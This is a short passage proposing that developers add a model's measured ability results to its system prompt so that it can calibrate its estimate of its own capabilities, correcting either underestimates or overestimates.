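Developers who have measured a model's ability could include the results in its system prompt. The model then wouldn't have to infer its overall ability from old descriptions of AI, and the results could correct an underestimate as easily as an overestimate. The model would still have to judge whether a particular task was easier or harder than those in the test.
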